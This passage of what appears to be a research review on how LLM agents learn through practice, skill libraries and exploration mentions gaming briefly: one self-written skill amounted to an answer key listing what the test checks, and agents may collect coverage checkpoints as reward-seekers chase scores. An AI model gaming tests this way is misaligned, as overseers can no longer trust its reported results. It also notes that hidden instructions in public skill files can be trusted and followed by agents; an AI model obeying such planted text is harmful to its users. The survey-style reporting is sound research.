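A bug that the model repairs a quarter of the time earns 0.55, while one it repairs half the time earns only 0.1. The formula therefore favors bugs that are hard but not impossible to repair.

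Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model did better than one trained on issues from human sources. Surprisingly, the results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, regardless of its difficulty. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the model too little information about how to write a better bug.

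The kind of bug mattered more. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when the prompt told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements. A model that kept inventing new bugs also did better than one that only repaired a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs.

A curriculum can also fail by proposing too many tasks that are too hard for the model. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 bugs of this kind, with four repair attempts at each. The model failed every attempt on 47 bugs, succeeded every time on three, and had mixed results on 13. Their training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learned nothing from the 50 bugs (79%) where all four attempts had the same result.

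The three Minecraft tasks from earlier show why. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that four attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

This is zero for the log and the diamond, and 87.5% for the stone pickaxe at its current success rate of 50%.

But a model may still be able to learn a task it always fails if it gets help. Liang and colleagues gave the 47 bugs that the first model had always failed to repair to a stronger model, which repaired 17 of them at least once. They briefly trained the first model on some of these repairs and retested it on five of the 47 bugs. It now repaired three of the five some of the time, so it could continue learning from its own attempts.

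Their full method trains the model on the teacher's repairs, then has it practise tasks where its results are mixed and the teacher does better. This raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1%, and a version that used the teacher with less careful selection reached 29.9%. Careful selection therefore added only 1.8 points, which fits with what Wei and colleagues found.

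### Who judges the practice?

Practice with real objects is harder to organize. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a robot that looks at the scene, chooses a feasible task and compares pictures from before and after to judge whether it succeeded. In one six-hour session it made 456 attempts, and people had to restore the scene 30 times. The robot improved much less without a curriculum that took its past performance into account.

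*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) proposes having agents practise on copies of websites, where mistakes do no harm and a program can check the site's database to see whether, for example, an order went through.

The table compares who judges each agent's practice and where the learning goes.

| Agent | Judge of success | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4, reading game data | Task lists and skill library |
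| SIMA 2 | A Gemini model, watching video | The model's weights |
| Self-play SWE-RL and SWE-growth | Software tests | The model's weights |
| Robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* | A model comparing two pictures | The robot's control policy |
| Web agent on copied sites | A program that checks the database | The model's weights |

Some recent agents still learn without changing the model's weights. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps its skills as scripts and counts how often it uses each one. Every six minutes, it receives a fixed prompt to consult its exploration procedure, and it uses the record of its skills to decide what to explore. This gives it time to learn when users mostly ask for immediate results, a problem Voyager never had.

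Where an agent stores what it learns also affects how easily someone can undo a mistake. If Voyager's self-verification wrongly accepts a program, the program goes into the skill library, where a developer can read and delete it. If SIMA 2's grader wrongly accepts an attempt, training spreads the error across the model's weights, and nobody can simply remove it.

Some errors can still spread when the agent's weights are fixed. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that explores new environments and records what it learns in a memory, warns that wrong verdicts can carry over into later exploration. A lenient judge can similarly distort the curriculum, because the agent stops practising tasks it appears to have mastered.

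## Do stored skills help with later tasks?

Practice is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learned on later tasks. Voyager saves every program that passes self-verification to a *skill library*, a store of procedures that an agent can retrieve and reuse.

### How Voyager stores and retrieves a skill

When Voyager saves a program, GPT-3.5 first describes what it does in up to six sentences. Another model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The harness stores the program under this embedding.

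Software often compares two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.

When Voyager gets a new task, GPT-3.5 suggests in general terms how to do it. The harness embeds this suggestion together with feedback from the game and retrieves the five skills with the closest descriptions. It puts their code in GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 can call these skills in the program it writes.

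One of the stored programs that Wang, Xie and colleagues print smelts five pieces of raw iron. It calls an older skill for making a furnace, which must have passed self-verification and entered the library first. When the agent later had raw iron to smelt, any sensible suggestion for the task would have mentioned a furnace, which would help bring the furnace skill into the five skills retrieved. GPT-4 then wrote a program that checks for a furnace, calls the older skill if there isn't one, puts the furnace in a free space next to the agent, and smelts the iron with coal. That program joined the library too, where a program for making iron tools could call it.

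A skill that passes once may still fail later. The smelting program never checks whether the agent has coal. Another stored program turns logs into planks. If the agent has no logs, the program mines one but doesn't check which kind of wood it is, so it can't select a type of plank and stops with an error. The program probably passed because the agent was already carrying a log.

### Programs, lessons and weights

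Reflexion's agent stores written lessons instead of programs. A model has to interpret a lesson each time, whereas a program runs the same steps whenever the agent calls it, and one call can replace dozens of actions. But a lesson can be useful when the details of the task change, and it doesn't need an environment that can run code.

The policy formula from earlier shows how both differ from training. A stored item k, whether a lesson or a program, adds to what the model reads:

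π_θ(aₜ | hₜ, k, g)

Storing a skill doesn't change the model's weights, so the skill helps with a later task only if the harness retrieves it. Training does change the weights, which can affect every later action without retrieval.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trains a model while the model uses a skill library. The system retires a skill once the model has learned it, and can create the skill again if the model forgets it and starts to fail.

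Many recent skills fall between a program and a lesson. In a format that Anthropic published in 2025, a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills, although the total may include duplicates from different sources.

### Did the library help Voyager?

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested Voyager's library in two ways, with three runs per condition. For the first test, they counted how many rounds of writing and running code the agent needed to make its first tool from each material, up to a limit of 160. All three runs succeeded unless the table shows otherwise.

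| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run) |

Voyager's skill library made little or no difference to how many rounds wooden and stone tools took, probably because the agent had few skills to reuse early on. Iron tools took fewer rounds with the library, but results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. The single diamond tool could also be chance. Voyager kept its lead over AutoGPT without the library, so most of that lead must have come from something else.

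The transfer test is more informative. The agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to complete four tasks it hadn't done before. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT, so Voyager's curriculum played no part. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful runs, out of a maximum of 50, and how many of the three runs succeeded.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
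|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | 0/3 | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with the library and 11 without it, so the main benefit was speed: tasks took about 19 rounds on average instead of 30. The library also helped AutoGPT, which succeeded in four runs instead of none, so the skills were useful to an agent that hadn't written them. But AutoGPT with the library did much worse than Voyager without it.

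These figures leave out the work of building the library. If the library came from a run of 160 rounds and saves about 11 rounds per task, the agent would need about 15 such tasks to make up for the time spent practising. But the practice also served Voyager's goal of discovering items, so it wasn't only preparation for later tasks.

### What a ready-made library shows

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a Minecraft agent a prebuilt library of 40 basic skills and 183 larger ones. Each larger skill is a program that checks its own requirements. If the agent tries to mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, the program first runs the skill for making one, which checks its requirements in the same way. Because the code handles this backward decomposition, the language model doesn't have to plan those steps.

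The agent obtained a diamond within five minutes in 22% of 120 runs, within ten minutes in 93%, and within 15 minutes in all of them. This shows how much an agent can do with reliable skills, but not whether it can learn them, because the researchers had already developed the skills.

The same library also produced very different results with different models, because the agent needed knowledge of the game to choose the right skills. In one test, the agent had to decide which weapons and armour to make before fighting a monster. With LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, the agent won four of eight fights against a zombie. After the researchers trained the model on questions and answers from a Minecraft wiki, the agent won all eight, and the results were the same for spiders and skeletons.

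### Can agents write useful skills for themselves?

*SkillWeaver* (2025) applies Voyager's approach to websites. The agent proposes a skill, practises it, turns the successful steps into a Python function, and tests and debugs the function. The skills raised its success rate by 31.8% on WebArena and by 39.8% on real websites, in relative terms (a rise from 20% to 28% would be 40%). Weaker agents gained between 40% and 130%, partly because they could use functions written by stronger ones. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) lists Agent Skill Induction, also from 2025, as another system that stores programs and checks them by running them.

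Agents do much worse when they write skills without practising first. SkillsBench has 87 tasks, in areas such as science, finance and software, that software can score as passed or failed. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness, and every combination improved. For three of these, Li, Liu and colleagues also had agents write their own skills:

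| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In this test, one session read the task and wrote a skill for it, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. The first session therefore had little experience to draw on, and the skill it wrote mostly restated the model's existing assumptions.

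Sometimes those beliefs were wrong. In a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the agent had written in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres. By the original test, both attempts that used the skill were wrong by a factor of about a thousand, though the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well. In other runs, writing the skill took up effort that the agent needed for the task. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact items the test would check, so it was an answer key rather than a reusable procedure.

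In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, though, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why scores fell by 11 points, so something else about the setup probably contributed. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their skills after seeing them fail. The study used 207 tasks from SkillsBench and two similar benchmarks. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

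| Model | No skill | Skill written in advance | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

Skills written in advance again made almost no difference, but revising them seems to have helped a great deal. Some of the gain came from the extra attempt that each revision gave the agent. To test the skills separately from the extra attempts, the researchers took the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first, froze the final skills and ran fresh agents with them three times. These agents solved 22 of the 52 tasks on average, compared with seven for agents with the original skills, so the revised skills were useful in themselves.

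Some of the content in GPT-5.5's revised skills was specific to that model. On the same 52 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 9 with its own original skills, 17 with GPT-5.5's revised skills, and 26 with skills it had revised itself.

Tan and colleagues tested each skill on the same task they used to revise it. Their results show that an agent can write down how to do a task it once failed, but they don't show whether the skill will help with a different task.

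In *From Memory to Skills*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, works through one set of tasks, then uses what it stored when doing later ones. It records individual steps and looks for procedures that recur across several tasks. A procedure becomes a skill only if the steps linked to it have led to better results than other steps and recent evidence still fits it. Software then checks that the skill uses only tools and evidence found in the agent's records.

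| Type of task | Plain agent | Stored experience, no skills | Stored experience and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 39% | 47% |
| Software engineering | 38% | 42% | 54% |
| Short programming problems | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| Knowledge work | 45% | 45% | 53% |

Turning procedures into skills raised scores by 6 to 12 percentage points. The gain in software engineering is less certain than it looks, because the scores suggest only 26 tasks, so the last two columns would differ by three tasks. Still, scores rose in all five areas. Skills from one area also raised scores in another, by about four points on average.

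How an agent makes its skills matters, since some other methods in the same comparison did worse than an agent that stored nothing. EvoSkill, which also builds skills from past runs, scored 27% in software engineering, compared with 38% for the agent that stored nothing.

### Finding the right skill

An agent with thousands of skills has to find the right one and recognize that it applies. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested this with 34,198 real skills from public collections. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the search harder in stages:

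| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| The human-written skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same skills, but a free choice of which to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| A search of the whole collection, including those skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| A search of the collection without those skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
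| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

By the last search, most of the benefit was gone, and both Qwen and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse than with no skills. Claude seems to have coped better by ignoring skills that didn't fit, since it loaded any skill in only 16% of those runs.

Liu, Ji and colleagues argue that the skills in SkillsBench are too closely tailored to its tasks. For example, the skills for a task about counting days of flooding named the right data service, gave the address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days. According to SkillsBench, contributors wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, and its creators rejected any that gave away a solution. Either way, an agent will rarely find skills that match its task this closely in a public collection.

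Better searching helps agents find the right stored skills. A single embedding search, much like Voyager's, found 47% of the right skills in its top five results. Claude found 65.5% when it could rewrite its query, read the candidates and search again.

Rewriting the retrieved skills for the task at hand helped too, if they were relevant to begin with. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the human-written skills, but fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.9%, when it didn't. The agent also made a trial attempt at the task before rewriting the skills, so some of the gain may have come from that attempt. Kimi's score dropped from 33.5% to 26.7% when the human-written skills were included, perhaps because it misjudged which skills were useful.

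Public collections also carry a security risk. Li's survey cites evidence that an attacker can hide instructions in a skill file, which a personal agent may then trust and follow.

### Keeping a library in working order

A skill, like Voyager's program for making planks, can enter a library after succeeding by luck. Tan and colleagues measured how common this is by rerunning tasks that an agent had first solved after revising a skill. On average, 41% of the successes held up with SkillRevise, an earlier method for revising skills, compared with 86% with their own method.

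The method has a model check each instruction in a skill against the record of the run and label the result. If the agent followed an instruction and still failed, the instruction may be wrong. If the agent didn't follow it, the instruction may be right but need clearer wording. The agent repaired 24 of the 52 failed tasks with these labels and 19 without them. It also repaired fewer without them in the reruns.

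Tang and colleagues instead keep track of how each skill performs after it enters the library. They estimate its reliability as

η = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A skill that has worked on its only use scores 0.67 rather than 1, while one that has worked nine times out of ten scores 0.83. The system archives low-scoring skills or keeps them on probation.

Even a correct skill can lower performance when it doesn't suit the task. On SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with human-written skills, often because the skill prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have worked. Li, Liu and colleagues propose that skill writers state when a skill applies and include a simpler alternative, but they didn't test this. Tang and colleagues tested a filter that checks whether a retrieved skill suits the situation, and removing it lowered success by about two to four points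 in every area.

A skill can also go out of date, for example if a website moves a button that a stored program clicks. None of these experiments changed a website or tool after the agent had learned to use it. Voyager's new world had a different landscape but the same rules. Tang and colleagues' agent stores facts about its environment separately from its skills, so a skill for installing software can use the right command for the operating system. That should make some changes easier to handle. If a skill stops working, its reliability score will fall, but only after it has caused some failures.

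Providing too many skills may also reduce their benefit. On SkillsBench, skills raised scores by 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but by only 10 points on tasks with four or more. The tasks in the two groups also differed, so the number of skills may not be the cause.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes three ways to keep a skill library small. The harness deletes a skill after five rounds without use, merges a new skill with an existing one if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, and turns some widely useful skills into standing rules that appear in every prompt. Deleting unused skills could remove one that is important but rarely needed. The system that retires absorbed skills is more cautious, because it protects new skills until there is enough evidence to judge them. If a skill proves harmful, the system removes it permanently and rejects close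 copies.

Li reports that libraries can fail badly without this kind of upkeep. But how often agents use a skill is a poor guide to whether to keep it. In SkillFlow-Bench, a benchmark Li also describes, agents used skills often but did not necessarily benefit from them.

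## Do the three goals help or hinder one another?

A skill library helps with later tasks, but an agent may also have to learn or communicate in the middle of a task. A robot heating soup can open a cupboard to see what's inside, or ask its owner where the pans are. Either step takes time away from heating the soup but might save time later. Comparing whole systems doesn't show which effect is larger, because agents like Voyager differ from others in much more than their goals. A few experiments give better evidence by changing the goal and keeping most other things the same.

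### Measuring exploration

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained the same small models towards different goals. To reward exploration, they first needed a way to score it. For each environment, software uses the game engine's data to list *checkpoints*: places the agent can reach, objects it can handle, and actions that work there, such as opening a drawer. *Exploration coverage* is the share of the M checkpoints that the agent finds:

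coverage(τ) = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

Here τ is the record of the run, and 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if checkpoint cᵢ appears in it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the kitchen robot's list has ten checkpoints: three places (counter, fridge and cupboard), four objects (soup, pan and two bowls) and three actions (opening the cupboard, switching on the stove and running the tap). After visiting the counter and the fridge and handling the soup and both bowls, the robot has reached five, so its coverage is 50%. Picking up the soup again adds nothing. Going to the cupboard, opening it and taking out the pan reaches three more checkpoints and raises coverage to 80%.

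Software detects each checkpoint by matching text in the record, so the score, unlike Voyager's success check, doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

### Training on tasks alone narrows exploration

Ye and colleagues told agents to explore three text worlds for up to 100 steps, without giving them a task. Besides ALFWorld, they used ScienceWorld, which has equipment for simple experiments, and TextCraft, which has crafting recipes. They tested two models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks. This training cut Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6%.

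Much of the drop came from stopping early. Averaged over the three worlds, Qwen2.5-7B took about 50 steps before the training and 9 after it, but still found more than half as much. Early stopping doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because in ALFWorld Qwen3-4B found slightly less after the training even though it took more steps (36 instead of 19).

In one bedroom, a task-trained agent stopped after a single step without touching anything and wrote in its summary that it needed to explore. Another agent, which had also practised exploring, spent 49 steps in the same room and reached 87% coverage. It learned that it could carry only one object at a time and that the game gave the same reply, "Nothing happens", to every invalid command.

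### Practising both goals

The researchers then compared three kinds of training. In all three, the model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that scored above the group's average. *Task-only* training scores an attempt 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 otherwise. *Exploration-only* training sets no task and uses coverage as the score. *Interleaved* training mixes the two, with five task attempts for every exploration.

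The experiment tested each version in two ways. In direct execution, the agent starts on the task immediately. In *explore-then-act*, the agent first explores without knowing the task, then writes a summary of what it found. The harness adds this summary to the prompt, as it would a stored lesson or skill. The table shows average success rates across the three worlds.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first |
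|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Task-only | 73.9% | 73.5% | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Exploration-only | 48.7% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| Interleaved | 77.2% | 79.5% | 70.9% | 73.1% |

Practising exploration made the agents better at tasks, even when they didn't explore before starting. Exploration-only training doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate without rewarding task completion, although some of that gain probably came from learning which commands the games accept. Interleaving exploration and task training beat task-only training by 3.3 percentage points on average, with gains of 5.9 points in ALFWorld, 3.7 in TextCraft and only 0.3 in ScienceWorld.

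One reason may be that coverage gives the model more to learn from. The model learns nothing from eight failed attempts at a task, as with the hardest bugs in SWE-growth, but eight explorations are less likely to all find the same share of the checkpoints.

Too much exploration, however, lowered task success. In a separate test on ALFWorld, Ye and colleagues varied the mixture while keeping the total amount of training fixed, so every exploration replaced a task attempt. Qwen3-4B's direct success rate was 84.6% with task-only training, 90.5% with five task attempts per exploration, 82.7% with three explorations per task attempt, and 60.9% with ten explorations per task attempt. The researchers chose the five-to-one mixture because it did best in this test, so the ALFWorld result in the main comparison may be slightly too favourable.

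### What changes during a task

In one kitchen, the task was to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. An agent with interleaved training and a detailed summary finished in seven steps. A task-only agent with a vague summary took much longer to find the mug, then tried to cool it while away from the fridge. It spent its last five steps repeating that command, even though the game's output was "nothing happened" each time.

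Agents trained only on tasks often got stuck like this. In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% after task-only training and 24.9% after interleaved training. The rate of recovery from errors was 0% after task-only training and 20.1% after interleaved training.

Exploration should matter most when an environment differs from the ones in training. To test this, Ye and colleagues made three new versions of ALFWorld. In one they moved objects, in another they changed what an action required (for example, by closing a container that was normally open), and in the third they added similar objects as distractors. The task-only agent's success rate fell substantially. The success rate of the agent with interleaved training fell less, and was highest when the agent explored first.

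These success rates don't account for the extra steps that exploring takes. Exploring the bedroom for 49 steps would not be worthwhile for a single seven-step task, unless failure would have serious consequences or the agent had several tasks to do there.

### When exploring first does harm

Exploring first slightly lowered the success of untrained and task-only agents in the table above. Ye and colleagues tested the quality of the exploration separately from the ability to use it. They had different models explore, then gave each model's summary to the same untrained Qwen3-4B, which attempted the task.

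| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task-only training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Summaries from poor explorers made the other agent slightly worse, probably because they lengthened its prompt without adding much useful information. When exploration in ALFWorld was limited to ten steps, even the model with interleaved training produced summaries that lowered the success rate. Coverage is an imperfect guide to how useful a summary will be, since the explorer with the lowest coverage did the least harm of the three small models.

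Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% coverage with only a prompt to explore and none of this training. Narrow exploration is therefore not a limit of LLM agents in general, although it may still be a common result of training small models only on tasks. The comparison doesn't show why Opus 4.5 explores so well, because the model is both much stronger and trained differently.

All three environments are small and made of text, so coverage is easy to measure. Software can list every drawer in ALFWorld, but nobody has a complete list of everything to discover in a real kitchen or on a large website. The researchers also filtered the checkpoints by relevance, and in ALFWorld they included all the items the tasks involve, so rewarding an agent for finding those items may give it some indirect practice for the tasks.

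Coverage also gives every checkpoint the same weight, so learning that a fridge cools things counts no more than finding a fourth drawer. An agent might learn to collect checkpoints rather than useful knowledge, much as a reward-seeking model optimizes for its score. Ye and colleagues recognize that most real environments are too large to explore fully in advance, and suggest that future agents let the task guide what they explore.

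### Does training on tasks improve error recovery?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that training on tasks mainly improves error recovery and persistence over long runs. This seems to contradict the finding that task-only agents don't recover from errors.

One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded task success. It put both versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations, sampled 16 possible next actions from each, and scored them. In FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, the score was the exact value of each move, which could be calculated. In a programming task, where the agent can revise its program after seeing test results, the score was the share of tests the new program passed.

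In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better action only 42.8% of the time in FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming. In situations that the researchers had made worse, by making a bad move in FrozenLake or having a weaker model damage the program, it chose the better action 65.7% and 67.3% of the time. From these situations, it also succeeded more often than the untrained model, by 51.3% to 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% in programming. In a further test with 191 failed tool calls, the trained model corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

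The two studies may be compatible because they make different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compare task training with no training, while Ye and colleagues compare recovery under task-only training and interleaved training. Task training could improve recovery, and adding exploration could improve it further.

The recovery rate of 0% also covers only failed runs. A task-only agent that made a mistake in each of 100 runs might recover and finish the task in 70, and repeat the same useless command until the end in the other 30. Its recovery rate would be 70% across all runs but 0% across the failed ones. The interleaved agent's failed runs may also involve different tasks, so even the difference between 0% and 20.1% is only rough evidence.

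The type of feedback may matter too. A failed test can help a programmer find the fault, but an ALFWorld agent standing in the wrong place gets only the message "Nothing happens", which doesn't identify the mistake. Starting the untrained, task-only and interleaved agents from the same errors, in the same environments, would be the clearest way to settle the question.

The November study also found that the trained model often chose slightly worse actions than the untrained one early in each run, so it needed enough turns to benefit from its better recovery. The next table shows the percentage chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds with a quarter of the normal number of turns and with all of them.

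| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Quarter: untrained | Quarter: trained | Quarter: trained with varied limits | All: untrained | All: trained | All: trained with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Using tools | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

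With few turns, ordinary training didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse, probably because it gives the same reward to an agent that succeeds immediately and one that makes several mistakes first. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the number of turns during training and told the model how many it had left. This improved results at both turn limits, so a task-completion goal doesn't necessarily make an agent weak in its early turns.

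### Finding out what the goal is

In the experiments described so far, someone eventually told the agent what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a reasoning benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is built around a goal as vague as Hartmann and Koller's "Win the game". The prompt for the official tests tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

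Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last action. Every game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The agent therefore has a learning goal as part of its task-completion goal. It has to press keys to see what they do, work out which state to aim for, and then reach it.

The scoring discourages both too little exploration and too much. If a person who represents typical good play needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level score is

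(h / a)²

with an upper limit for agents that beat the person. An agent that never finishes the level gets zero. If the person takes 10 actions and the agent takes 15, the score is 44%, and if the agent takes 20, it is 25%. Exploratory actions count towards a, but thinking doesn't. An agent should therefore try something only if the result is likely to save more actions than it uses, which is the same reasoning as in the value of information.

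Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish on first sight. AI systems were far behind people in March 2026, when the best score on the official leaderboard was 0.50%. They improved very quickly after that:

| Model | Date of result | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
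| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Adapted | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results and describes both setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it used the adapter.

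OpenAI had already found that memory mattered in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. In the official setup, the model could see its past actions and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after every action. The oldest messages also disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters. The two changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model wrote to a sixth. (The official 7.8% seems to come from a different set of games, so it isn't comparable with the 38.3%.)

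GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. In the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% with medium reasoning to 62.7% with maximum reasoning. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium and 98.6% at maximum. More reasoning at each step partly makes up for forgetting earlier conclusions, but it adds little when the model can still use them. Exploration therefore helps with a task only if what the agent learned is still available when it acts.

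Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the setup. The setup does explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, because the model was the same. But the adapter can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months on the standard setup. The adapter also preserves only what the model has worked out for itself, whereas the foundation is more worried about harnesses that contain people's strategies for particular games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

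The foundation has good reason to keep the games behind its official scores private. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, argues that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, work on all 25 public games, so success on them isn't evidence of intelligent exploration. By that argument, the public games are also a poor test of whether exploration helps, even though Liew's agent scored 0.21 on them with a separate exploration phase and zero without it.

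Even the private scores don't measure exploration alone, since a model can also raise its score by remembering more, inferring rules better or planning shorter routes. But a model that explores poorly can't reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so it must have learned the rules and aims of most games efficiently.

### Working through a user

Sometimes the agent can't explore part of the environment because someone else controls it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated calls to a phone company, in which a language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can see the phone and change its settings.

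For example, a customer may say that mobile data isn't working abroad. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but it can't inspect the phone or change its settings directly. It must ask the customer to read the status bar, turn off airplane mode if it is on, and check the connection again. So the agent has to communicate with the customer both to learn what is wrong and to complete the task.

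Barres and colleagues compared this with a version that had no customer. In that version, the agent controlled both the account and the phone, and received a written description of the problem and what would count as solving it. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 52% without the customer to 34% when it had to work through the customer, and o4-mini's fell by 25 percentage points.

This comparison combines several difficulties, because an agent working with a customer has to find out what the problem is, give instructions the customer can follow, and cope with the customer's mistakes. Reviewers found mistakes by the simulated customer in 8 of 50 conversations, and in 3 of those the mistakes were serious enough to prevent success. These mistakes could account for some of the 18 points, but probably not most. The agents also tended to do better with customers described as comfortable with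 technology than with those described as having little technical knowledge.

In a third version, the agent had a customer but also received the correct sequence of actions for both. This raised success rates, and helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty. Planning became a larger problem as tasks got longer. Agents with a customer almost never completed tasks that took more than seven actions. Agents without one did better, but their lead was smaller on longer tasks (less than 20 points) than on shorter ones (30 to 40 points).

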